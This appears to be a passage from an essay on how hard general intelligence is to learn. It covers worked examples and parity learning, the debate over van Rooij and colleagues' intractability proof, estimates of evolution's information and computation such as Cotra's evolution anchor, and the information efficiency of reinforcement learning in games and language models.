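Suppose a teacher who knows the ten positions notes, after each hidden bit, whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. Whether this note changes from one step to the next depends on a single bit of the input. The learner therefore has 100 candidates for each of the ten steps, or 1,000 in all, instead of 17 trillion. With about 20 examples, the chance of a mistake is less than one in a thousand.

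A learner that sees only averages can now also succeed, because the right bit always matches the change at its step, while any other bit matches it half the time. If 10% of the teacher's notes are wrong, the right bit still matches about 82% of the time, and a few hundred examples are enough to reliably distinguish it from the others.

Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024 that transformers can benefit from worked steps. Without them, any gradient method of limited precision needs very many updates to learn a hidden parity. If training also scores the intermediate results and gives the model the correct earlier steps at each stage, a one-layer transformer can learn the parity in a single update.

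A broader result by Eran Malach, also from 2024, covers every computable function on binary inputs of a fixed length. Papazov and Flammarion (2025) report in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* that, under this result, even a linear model that writes one symbol at a time can PAC-learn any such function from examples that include the intermediate steps. This is possible because any computation can be broken into very simple steps, such as checking whether two earlier bits are both ones. A long computation still takes many steps, and someone has to supply them in the training examples.

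Papazov and Flammarion study inputs of any length, using a framework that Mark Gold introduced in 1967. The learner sees examples one at a time and revises its guess after each. It succeeds if it settles on the right function after finitely many mistakes, whatever the order of the examples. Gold proved that no algorithm can do this for all computable functions if it sees only inputs and outputs. One obstacle is that the learner can't always tell a wrong program from a slow one, since a program that hasn't answered yet may still do so.

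Giving the learner a rough upper limit on how long the hidden computation took removes this obstacle, because the learner can reject any candidate that runs longer. Papazov and Flammarion prove that such limits make every function a Turing machine can compute learnable in Gold's sense. They also consider a learner that sees everything the machine reads and writes but not its internal states, which they compare to a student watching a teacher at a blackboard. This learner only has to work out the behaviour of a machine with finitely many states and no tape.

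Gold's framework puts no limit on how long learning takes, however, and it can take an enormous number of examples. Papazov and Flammarion prove that no polynomial amount of well-chosen data is always enough to identify a function, even when the data includes full traces and a machine can compute the function in time proportional to the length of the input. For example, a machine may have rules that it uses only on a few very long inputs, and a student who never sees those inputs can't learn those rules.

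Worked steps can therefore make it easy to learn a method that would be infeasible to find by search, but only if the learner has a teacher who has already found it. They don't make the first discovery any easier. *Distillation*, in which a small model trains on the output of a larger one, can provide the same benefit when that output includes the worked steps.

### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

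Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that learning from data cannot produce human-like AI with any feasible amount of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw perfect examples from a distribution D of situations and the ways people might behave in them. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists and the difficulty is finding it.

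Formally, a situation s is a string of up to n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones that a person might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of choosing behaviours at random. The margin ε(n) and the method's chance of success may both shrink as situations become more complex, but neither may shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The method may therefore fail on most attempts, and when it succeeds, the program needs to be only slightly more human-like than random behaviour.

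The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which concerns inputs with one-bit answers. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does. Either a short, fast program gives the right answer every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist.

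If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, anyone could give it the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviours. They would run it several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best. If a perfect short program exists, the best one will very probably beat chance, and if none exists, it can't. Checking whether it beats chance would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so if that problem is intractable, Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

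Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that learning human-like behaviour in situations of realistic complexity takes astronomical resources. They extend this conclusion to individual capacities such as language and reasoning. They regard the systems companies build today as "decoys", which look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously.

### Guerzhoy's objections

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects that the examples in this reduction may have nothing to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues describe D as human behaviour when they set out the problem, but their proof lets D be any distribution a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the contradiction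 does not follow.

Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The same proof would then show that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done it since 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because it belongs to a class that contains hard puzzles.

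Guerzhoy's other main objection is that a learner might have built-in structure, or a prior, that suits human behaviour. Convolutional networks, for example, learn natural images relatively easily because they apply the same small filter across the whole picture, which suits objects that can appear anywhere in it. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody may ever find such a prior for human behaviour, and that the theorem already allows learners with any built-in structure. This objection therefore depends on the first, because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that a prior can help only if the distribution is not arbitrary.

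Van Rooij and her co-authors do not appear to have published a direct reply. In a later article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest restate the conclusion without discussing the objection and write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". The theorem can't support such a comparison, because it concerns how resources grow as situations become more complex and gives no number of operations or years for situations of any particular size.

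The best defence of the original argument may be that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary, because people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that they do so in practice, and adds that the learning problem may become easier if the data include their intermediate steps. The parity example also suggests that a machine could be human-like without inferring such rules from examples. A person who knows the ten positions can apply the rule, but somebody who sees only the inputs and answers will not guess it. A human-like machine would need to follow the rule once somebody explained it, which is much easier than guessing it.

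The low pass mark also counts against the claim that current systems fail to meet it. Random strings are almost never something a person would say, so chance performance is close to zero, and a chatbot that gives sensible replies to ordinary questions does far better. Van Rooij and colleagues predict that such systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, but the theorem concerns the share of situations that a system gets right. Even a very good system can make exponentially many errors, since an error rate of one in a million across all 100-bit situations gives about 10^24 errors.

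Guerzhoy's main objection therefore succeeds, and the theorem does not show that human-like AI is intractable. It does support a more general result, which Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, describes as a proof, under standard assumptions, that some efficiently sampled functions are not feasibly learnable, which theorists already knew. This result still refutes the argument that some learning method is guaranteed to reproduce human cognition feasibly because cognition is computable and data about it are plentiful. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

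Guerzhoy also argues from the existence of people. If producing beings that use language were intractable for a physical process, he reasons, then either the standard assumptions of complexity theory are false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. But intractability concerns how the required computation grows with the size of a problem. Evolution produced people only once, at one level of complexity, and may have done so with a very large but finite amount of computation.

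### From worst cases to natural tasks

The number of candidate rules is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn the right one. Suppose we change the parity rule so that the answer is yes when at least five of the ten hidden bits are ones. There are still 1.7 × 10^13 candidates, and it still takes 44 bits to name one. But each hidden bit now matches the answer about 62% of the time, while every other bit matches it 50% of the time. With about 1,200 examples, a learner can check the 100 positions separately and pick out the right ten with 99% confidence. This still works if some of the answers are wrong, but the learner needs more examples.

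Worst-case theorems identify families of problems that no efficient method can solve in every case. They rule out a guarantee that an efficient learner will succeed whatever the data, but they can't show whether a natural task resembles the hard cases or the easier ones.

These theorems also can't establish how much computation it takes to learn a single fixed task. If some program behaves like a person, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a "learner" that ignores its data and prints that program would solve their problem for human behaviour almost instantly. Nobody has such a learner, and finding one could take enormous resources. But that search would happen before learning starts, so their theorem doesn't count it.

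Many everyday skills probably contain parts of both kinds. To predict a middle digit of the product of two 20-digit numbers, a learner has to combine many digits and carries, and knowing a few of them helps very little. If the examples include the written working, each step needs only a multiplication table and a carry.

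## The biological record of what evolution spent and gained

Evolution is the only search known to have produced general cognitive abilities from scratch, with no teacher and no worked examples. Researchers have estimated its scale in bits, for the information selection has put into genomes, and in FLOP, for the computation nervous systems performed as they evolved.

### How selection puts information into genomes

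Each position in a DNA molecule holds one of four letters, so specifying it takes two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion positions, so it can hold at most about 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. The real amount is probably far smaller. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, count only the information that selection accounts for. If the same population evolved again under the same conditions, a letter under strong selection would come out the same, while a letter that makes no difference would be random. Selection leaves a detectable mark on less than 15% of the human genome, and even there many other sequences would do the same job.

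The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated in 1961 how fast selection adds information. If half of all offspring die before breeding, and selection alone decides which half, a favoured variant can at most double its share of the population in each generation. A variant that starts in one individual out of 1,024 therefore needs at least ten generations to take over. Without selection, its chance of ever taking over would be 1 in 1,024, the same as the chance of guessing ten yes-or-no answers correctly in a row, so selection has added ten bits in ten generations. Kimura assumed that selection accounted for far fewer deaths, and arrived at about 0.29 bits per generation. In 1995, Robert Worden derived a speed limit of typically a few bits per generation for a whole species, and only a fraction of a bit for any one part of the organism, such as the brain.

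Selection can gain information faster when recombination shuffles the genes of two parents than when each offspring has a single parent. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* (Carvajal-Rodríguez, 2024) credits David MacKay with showing this. In MacKay's model, every position in the genome is either good or bad, and the half of the population with the most good positions breeds. Suppose there are 10,000 positions and half of them are good in a typical individual. Individuals differ from the average by about 50 good positions, and breeding from the better half gains about 30 per generation. Shuffling keeps producing new combinations to select from, so in a large enough population nearly every position becomes good within about 250 generations. Without shuffling, good variants that arise in different individuals can't be combined, so their lines compete until only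 one survives, and the gain falls to about one position per generation.

Hledík and colleagues proved a general limit that covers both kinds of reproduction:

gain per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the size of the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce:

C = Σ x_g × w_g × log2(w_g)

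The sum runs over all genotypes g, where x_g is the share of the population with genotype g and w_g is the expected number of offspring of an individual with that genotype, relative to the population average. If half the population has twice the average number of offspring and the other half has none, C is one bit.

The factor N appears because each new generation requires N choices of a parent, or 2N with two parents, and selection can influence each choice. But the choices may all add the same information. Suppose that in an asexual population of 100, only the single carrier of a new variant may breed. Selection then contributes log2(100), or 6.6 bits, to each of 100 choices, but the population gains only 6.6 bits in total. This redundancy is why Kimura's and Worden's calculations, which left out chance, gave much stricter limits. Populations come close to the new limit only when selection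 on each position is weak. Strong selection also makes a variant spread much faster than it would by chance, and the selection used to influence its route leaves no information in the genome.

Weak selection can have a large total effect when it acts on many genome positions at once. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 positions each, where one variant at each position raised fitness by 1%. That variant ended up only about twice as common as the alternative, which amounts to 0.088 bits of information per position, or 88 bits in total. Maintaining those 88 bits against mutation required only 0.0012 bits per generation. Parts of the human genome with no detectable selection could therefore hold a lot of information in total.

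### The human line since the split from chimpanzees

If the human line separated from that of chimpanzees 6.5 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, about 260,000 generations have passed. At one bit per generation, selection has added 260,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes, which is roughly 16 pages of plain text. Other plausible dates and generation lengths change the result by a factor of about two.

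The assumed rate matters much more. Kimura's 0.29 bits per generation gives about 9 kilobytes. Worden concluded that the human brain differs from the chimpanzee brain by at most 5 kilobytes of genetic design information. Hledík and colleagues consider a much higher rate. They take a population with an effective size of 10,000 (the size of an idealized population in which chance has the same influence) and a cost of selection of 0.03 bits, which means that expected numbers of offspring typically differ from the average by about 20%. With two parents, the limit is 600 bits per generation, which would give the human line about 20 megabytes since the split. Hledík and colleagues think populations are unlikely to have gained information this fast for long, because some selection was probably strong and selection may have changed direction, undoing earlier gains.

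The range from 9 kilobytes to 20 megabytes is wide, but even its upper end is less than 3% of the genome's capacity. It includes everything that selection changed, such as teeth, hips and immune systems, but only what the human line added to the genome it inherited. A small gain in bits does not show that human abilities are simple, because a few bits can have large effects if they adjust something the genome already builds, for example by making the brain grow for longer.

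The number of trials is easier to estimate. An effective population of 10,000 over 260,000 generations amounts to 2.6 billion lives. If selection gained one bit per generation, that is 10,000 lives per bit. Selection needed so few trials because it could build on partial improvements, unlike a blind search.

### The genomic bottleneck

A human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, according to *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Even at one bit per synapse, describing 10^14 synapses would take about 17,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. A wiring diagram would take even more, because it takes 36 bits to specify one neuron out of 86 billion. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck* in 2019.

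Small animals do not face the same limit. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,500 synapses. Specifying one of its neurons takes just over eight bits, so a list of all its connections needs about 62,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits.

The human genome must instead encode rules for growing a brain and for changing it through experience. A rule that connects every cell of one type to its nearest neighbours of another type takes few bits to encode but can wire up millions of cells. Convolutional networks save information in a similar way by reusing one small filter. Zador argues that such rules give animals much of their ability at birth and make the rest quick to learn. In 2024, he and his colleagues tested a version of this idea by training a small artificial network to generate the weights of a much larger one. This compressed the weights by several orders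 of magnitude. In some cases the large network, before any training of its own, performed nearly as well as a fully trained one.

The bottleneck limits how much information the genome passes on, but it doesn't determine how much of an adult's ability is innate. Short rules can produce elaborate results, as Rule 110's single byte does. The bottleneck helps explain how evolution could find a working brain, because evolution searched among compact sets of rules, which are far fewer than the possible wiring diagrams. But every child has to grow and train a brain again, so a large part of the work of producing human ability is repeated in each generation.

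### The computation in evolution

The common estimate of 10^41 operations for all of evolution comes from Cotra's report. It is one of several *biological anchors*, which are estimates of the computation needed for advanced AI based on quantities in biology. This one, the *evolution anchor*, covers all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra multiplies three rough figures:

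- **Time.** The first nervous systems probably appeared when animals separated from other complex organisms, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 10^16 seconds.
- **Population.** Most animals throughout this period were tiny. Cotra uses nematode worms as a stand-in for the average ancestor, and takes their number to be about 10^21 at any one time, the middle of a range from 10^20 to 10^22.
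- **Computation per animal.** She assumes that a nematode's nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP per second, a little more than one for each synapse in *C. elegans*.

The last two figures give 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. Including large brains would not change the total much. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second each perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms, and for most of history there were far fewer people.

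Nearly all of this computation took place in animals that have no human descendants. Counting only the human line since its split from chimpanzees gives a much smaller figure. Ten thousand brains running at 10^15 FLOP per second for 6.5 million years perform about 2 × 10^33 FLOP, which is 50 million times less than the evolution anchor. The real population was larger than this effective size, so the true figure may be ten or a hundred times higher. The rest of the 10^41 FLOP counts, at most, as computation whose results the human line inherited.

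Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that the amount of computation in the anchor, or less, would be enough to train a transformative AI system with the methods of 2020. She did not intend the anchor as a best guess of what AI requires.

### Objections to the evolution anchor

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 draft by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects objections to Cotra's figure and estimates how much each would change it.

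| Change to the estimate | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 10^41 |
| Add one simulated world, as detailed as a video game or a model of the atmosphere | Still 10^41, because the world adds only 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 |
| Simulate people and their surroundings atom by atom | 10^60 |
| Start from the Earth's energy supply and the physical limits of computing | 10^45 |
| Start from the Earth's energy supply and the efficiency of the human body | Best guess 2 × 10^37, upper bound 2 × 10^40 |
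| Allow for the possibility that evolution on Earth was lucky | 10^41 to 10^47 |

Nuño Sempere and Jennifer Lin both objected that Cotra counts only neurons. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment. Sempere suggested the video game Minecraft and current models of the atmosphere as examples. Running either one for 10^16 seconds would add almost nothing to Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP, but a single copy of Minecraft would not be enough for 10^21 animals. If each animal needed its own simulation at that level of detail, the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. Doubling Cotra's estimate, however, would provide 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second to simulate each square metre of the Earth's surface, which may be plenty if the animals in each area can share the simulation.

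The figure of 10^60 comes from a blogger who assumed one FLOP per second for each atom in 10 billion people, then multiplied the result by a million to cover other life and the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt note that one FLOP is almost certainly too little to simulate an atom for a second, and that the factor of a million is arbitrary. It is also unclear why evolving intelligence would require simulating individual atoms. Simulating atoms or the environment matters only to someone who wants to repeat evolution in software. An estimate of how much neural computation evolution itself used can leave both out, because the environment already existed.

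Ege Erdil estimated evolution's computation from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, rather than by counting animals. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of outer space, the Sun's energy would be enough for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil reduced this to 10^36 FLOP a year because the Earth is much warmer, real systems are far less efficient, most of the energy plays no part in evolution, and one FLOP takes hundreds of erasures. Over a billion years, the total is 10^45 FLOP.

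Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's limit with the energy that a human body uses per FLOP, assuming that people convert energy into computation more efficiently than the Earth as a whole does. Their upper bound of 2 × 10^40 is only five times lower than Cotra's estimate, although their best guess is several thousand times lower. A body uses about 100 watts while its brain performs perhaps 10^15 FLOP per second. At that efficiency, a billion years of sunlight would power about 4 × 10^46 FLOP, so the upper bound requires that less than a millionth of the energy went into computation. That is conceivable, since photosynthesis captures only about a thousandth of the energy and animals eat only part of what plants produce. But the assumed fraction largely determines the result, so the revision is weak independent support for Cotra's figure.

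Other considerations suggest that a deliberate designer would need much less computation than evolution. Cotra points out that the size of a natural population depends on how many animals its surroundings can support, so it may be larger than the search requires. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, because a clever animal may die of disease or bad luck, whereas a designer can test for the desired skill directly. Cotra did not lower her estimate to account for these differences, partly to compensate for computation she had not counted, such as the activity of DNA in animals with very few neurons.

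Under the limit proved by Hledík and colleagues, the maximum gain in information is proportional to population size. Halving a population that gains information at the maximum rate therefore also halves its gain, and the number of lives per bit stays the same. But a species with 10^12 worms and a cost of selection of 0.03 bits could in theory gain 3 × 10^10 bits in a generation, about 150 times what the genome of *C. elegans* can hold, so most of those worms must have been redundant for the search. The search could therefore have used far fewer of the worms that dominate Cotra's estimate, but the possible reduction is probably much smaller for populations like those of early humans.

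More fundamentally, FLOP may be the wrong unit. Estimates of the human brain's computation alone range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Ahuja and Schmidt also cite an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Cotra's ancestral population would perform that much computation in about two seconds. Two seconds of evolution in worms produce nothing comparable to GPT-4, so ability does not depend on the amount of computation alone. Part of the explanation is that GPT-4 learned from text written by people, and so benefited from what evolution and culture had already produced.

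### Whether evolution was lucky

All these figures describe a search that succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely it was, because planets where it didn't evolve have no observers. This *observer selection effect* makes a single success weak evidence that evolution would succeed again. If only one suitable planet in a trillion produced intelligence, a good chance of repeating the result would require about a trillion runs, or 10^53 FLOP.

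Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose one theory implies that intelligence evolves on one planet in ten, and another implies that it evolves on one in ten billion. Some hold that we should favour theories on which more observers exist, which would favour the first theory by a billion to one. Others hold that our existence fits both theories equally well, as long as each implies that somebody exists. On the second view, we need other evidence to tell how lucky evolution was.

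The physicist Brandon Carter thought human intelligence was very lucky to have evolved, because intelligent life would ordinarily take so long to evolve that its star would burn out first, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets* recounts. In the model that grew out of his argument, evolution had to pass through several *hard steps*, each unlikely to happen in the time available. If there are n such steps and they must happen in order, the chance of completing them all within a time t is roughly proportional to t^n.

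This formula greatly reduces the computation needed to make up for bad luck. With six hard steps, a run about 2,000 times as long has the same chance of success as 10^20 runs of the original length. Erdil used a model by the economist Robin Hanson, with about six hard steps and one expanding civilization for every 10^20 planets, to argue that correcting for luck would raise the evolution anchor by at most a factor of about a million.

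Convergent evolution, in which separate lines evolve similar abilities, provides evidence that largely avoids the selection effect. Octopuses are not our ancestors, so we would exist to ask the question even if they had never become intelligent. In a set of slides, Shulman argues that octopuses, crows and elephants reached their level of intelligence fairly easily from an ancestor that resembled a flatworm. This rules out a hard step to that level much after the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, but leaves three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may also evolve easily, there may be a hard step between the intelligence of a chimpanzee or crow and that of a person, or the shared ancestor may have been lucky to have an unusually extensible nervous system. In the last case, octopuses and crows are not fully independent evidence, because both inherited that ancestor's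 design.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They propose that the Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for humans and for some of the organisms that had to come before them, such as complex cells and animals, and that each step followed fairly quickly once the environment allowed it. On this view, humans evolved "on time", neither early nor late. An innovation that appears only once in the record need not have been improbable. The first organisms to develop it may have prevented others from doing so, or other lineages that developed it may have died out.

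Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that a model with roughly three to nine hard steps explains the timing of life's history reasonably well, and that fewer steps also work if waiting for the right conditions took up part of the time. The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the dates alone, because both allow long gaps between major innovations. Evidence that a step happened soon after a particular environmental change, or more than once, would favour the account by Mills and colleagues.

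The timing of any hard steps matters for the evolution anchor. The origin of life and of complex cells came before the first neurons, so even if they were unlikely, that would not add to the computation needed to evolve intelligence from simple nervous systems. Octopuses and crows provide evidence about much of what followed, but no other lineage has repeated the last stretch, from the abilities of an ape to those of a person. Erdil argues that this stretch took less than 10 million years, whereas hard steps should on average be hundreds of millions of years apart. With six hard steps in five billion years, the chance that a particular one took so little time is about 1%. This is good evidence against a hard genetic step in our recent ancestors, but it doesn't show that genetic change alone produced human abilities, because those ancestors had begun to accumulate culture too.

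## Measurements of machine learning by trial and error

Engineers who train machines by reinforcement learning can count every attempt and the computation it took, whereas estimates of the number of trials in evolution rest on guesses. The engineers' counts range from a few hundred attempts to hundreds of millions of games. Much of that variation comes from how good the learner already was when the counting began.

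### What an update changes

Suppose a language model attempts the same maths problem eight times. A checking program finds two of the answers correct, so the average score is 0.25. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two correct attempts, in proportion to their lead of 0.75 over the average. It lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong attempts, in proportion to their shortfall of 0.25. In symbols, the model's weights change in the direction

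Σ (R_i − R̄) × ∇ log π(a_i)

where R_i is the score of attempt a_i, R̄ is the average score, and π(a_i) is the probability the model gave to that attempt. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises the next quantity fastest.

The formula gives every token in an attempt the same credit. If a correct attempt includes a pointless detour, the detour becomes more likely too. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the weights don't change. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would therefore go through about 12,500 groups of eight before one changed its weights.

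In pre-training, the text supplies the right answer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel illustrates how this differs from trial and error with the words "The sky is". A pre-training update immediately makes the next word, "blue", more likely. A model learning by trial and error would have to guess words from a vocabulary of about 100,000, and would learn from each wrong guess only that it was wrong.

### Bits per attempt

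Let p be the learner's *pass rate*, the share of its attempts that succeed. Being told the right answer yields −log2 p bits, so a learner gains more the less it expected that answer. A signal of success or failure yields on average at most the *binary entropy* of p:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits from being told the answer | Most bits from success or failure |
|---|---|---|
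| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |

At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, one worked answer carries as much information as about 92,000 scored attempts. At a pass rate of 1 in 2, a worked answer and a scored attempt carry the same amount of information.

On average, the right answer carries at least as much information as the success signal, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether their own was correct. Patel's comparison gives the opposite result when the chance of success is above 1 in 2, but only because its formula for the right answer measures the surprise at one particular answer, while its formula for the success signal averages over both outcomes.

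Patel's more important point concerns how long a learner stays in each row of the table. If each tenfold improvement in pass rate takes about the same computation, as the scaling laws for pre-training suggest, then going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes four stages of equal computation, and the success signal is weak in nearly all of them. This is a good reason to pre-train a model before reinforcement learning starts and to give it easy tasks before hard ones.

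### Bits per token

Attempts at hard tasks are also long. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how this affects the information a model receives. A token of training text can supply at most about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick one token out of a typical vocabulary. Ord estimates that it supplies about 3 bits for most of pre-training, because a model that has already learned a good deal about language can predict much of what comes next.

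Reasoning models of early 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens on a hard maths problem before receiving a score, so they got less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour or two runs to a million tokens, which would give the model less than one bit per million. Pre-training therefore offers between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token. The ratio per FLOP is similar if generating and learning from a token takes about as much computation in both kinds of training.

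These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord cautions that they may matter less than they seem to. One way around these limits is to give partial credit, so that a program that passes seven tests out of ten scores 0.7 instead of 0. Ord doubts, though, that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score. Grading each step of the reasoning would provide more information, but Patel notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trouble making this work for language models.

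Some bits are also more useful than others. Pre-training text includes the exact wording of many hasty comments on discussion boards, whereas information about whether a model succeeded at a task is always relevant to that task. Patel adds that a text explaining how to do something rarely records the mistakes and corrections made along the way, which a model does encounter in its own attempts. A few bits can have a large effect if they select among procedures the learner already has, since two bits are enough to choose one of four, but learning the procedures in the first place takes far more.

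A third reply is that Ord's ratio does not by itself explain why returns would diminish faster in reinforcement learning. Suppose every bit takes 10,000 times as much computation to learn in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of computation, this moves the whole curve four factors of ten to the right and leaves its slope unchanged. Returns diminish faster only if the information per FLOP falls during training, as it does when attempts get longer. When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model, the average attempt grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of attempts, total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many attempts, which would halve the slope.

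### Games against oneself

The best-documented counts of trials come from games. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, started with the rules and random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games over 40 days. A person who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000.

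The results of 29 million games carry at most 29 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. But AlphaGo Zero also got a richer training signal from every move. It explored 1,600 simulated continuations before each move, and training then shifted the network towards the choices this search produced. The method requires an exact simulator of the game, which for Go is just the rules. Patel points out that self-play also keeps the information in each result close to its maximum, because an opponent of equal strength keeps the win rate near one half.

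In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a team of five networks, beat the world champions at a restricted version of the video game Dota 2. In ten months of training, it had played about 45,000 years of the game, or roughly half a billion games at 45 minutes each. A professional with 20,000 hours of practice has played for a little over two years. OpenAI's designers also gave the networks small rewards for events such as collecting gold, because a single result after 45 minutes provided too little feedback.

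OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2 over ten months, using an estimated 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. During that time, the developers repeatedly changed the network and its inputs. A new copy trained from scratch with the final design took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and won 98% of its games against the original. Most reports of training computation cover only a final run like this one, so they leave out the computation used to find the design.

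### Reinforcement learning on top of a language model

For language models, the most systematic public measurements come from Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They describe performance r after an amount of computation C by an S-shaped curve:

r(C) = r_0 + (A − r_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

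Here r_0 is the performance before training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation that yields half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Going from a tenth of the possible gain to nine tenths takes 81^(1/B) times as much computation, which is 81 times as much if B is 1 and 6,561 times as much if B is one half.

Khatri and colleagues found that some training recipes have higher performance ceilings than others, while many finer details mainly change how fast a model approaches its ceiling. Using their recommended recipe, ScaleRL, they could forecast the results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part. If each chip did 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that run used about 10^23 FLOP, a little more than OpenAI Five used. The forecasts cover only performance on held-out problems of the kind the model trained on, not how well the skill transfers to other tasks.

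The starting model mattered most. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that a larger model in these experiments matched one with 8 billion weights after a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. This saving came partly from the larger model's pre-training, which had already used more computation.

Frontier companies publish much less, so Ord worked from their launch charts. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a November 2025 paper, he compared two ways of improving OpenAI's o1 model on AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils. Letting the model write 100 times as much before answering raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Training it with 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised its score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. This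 is consistent with the combined training curves of o1 and its successor, o3, which rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

Ord then argued that such increases would soon become unaffordable. While reinforcement learning makes up only 1% of all training computation, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by about 9%. But a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that point, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further gains became expensive.

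The research group Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agreed that, for tasks a model can already do given enough time, longer answers often seem a better use of computation than more training. But it would treat the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts whose original versions had no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better methods can also change the slope. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, an older method, though with far less computation than o1 or o3 used. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in computation needed for the same improvement, so doubling it at the frontier would reduce Ord's 10,000-fold figure to 100-fold.

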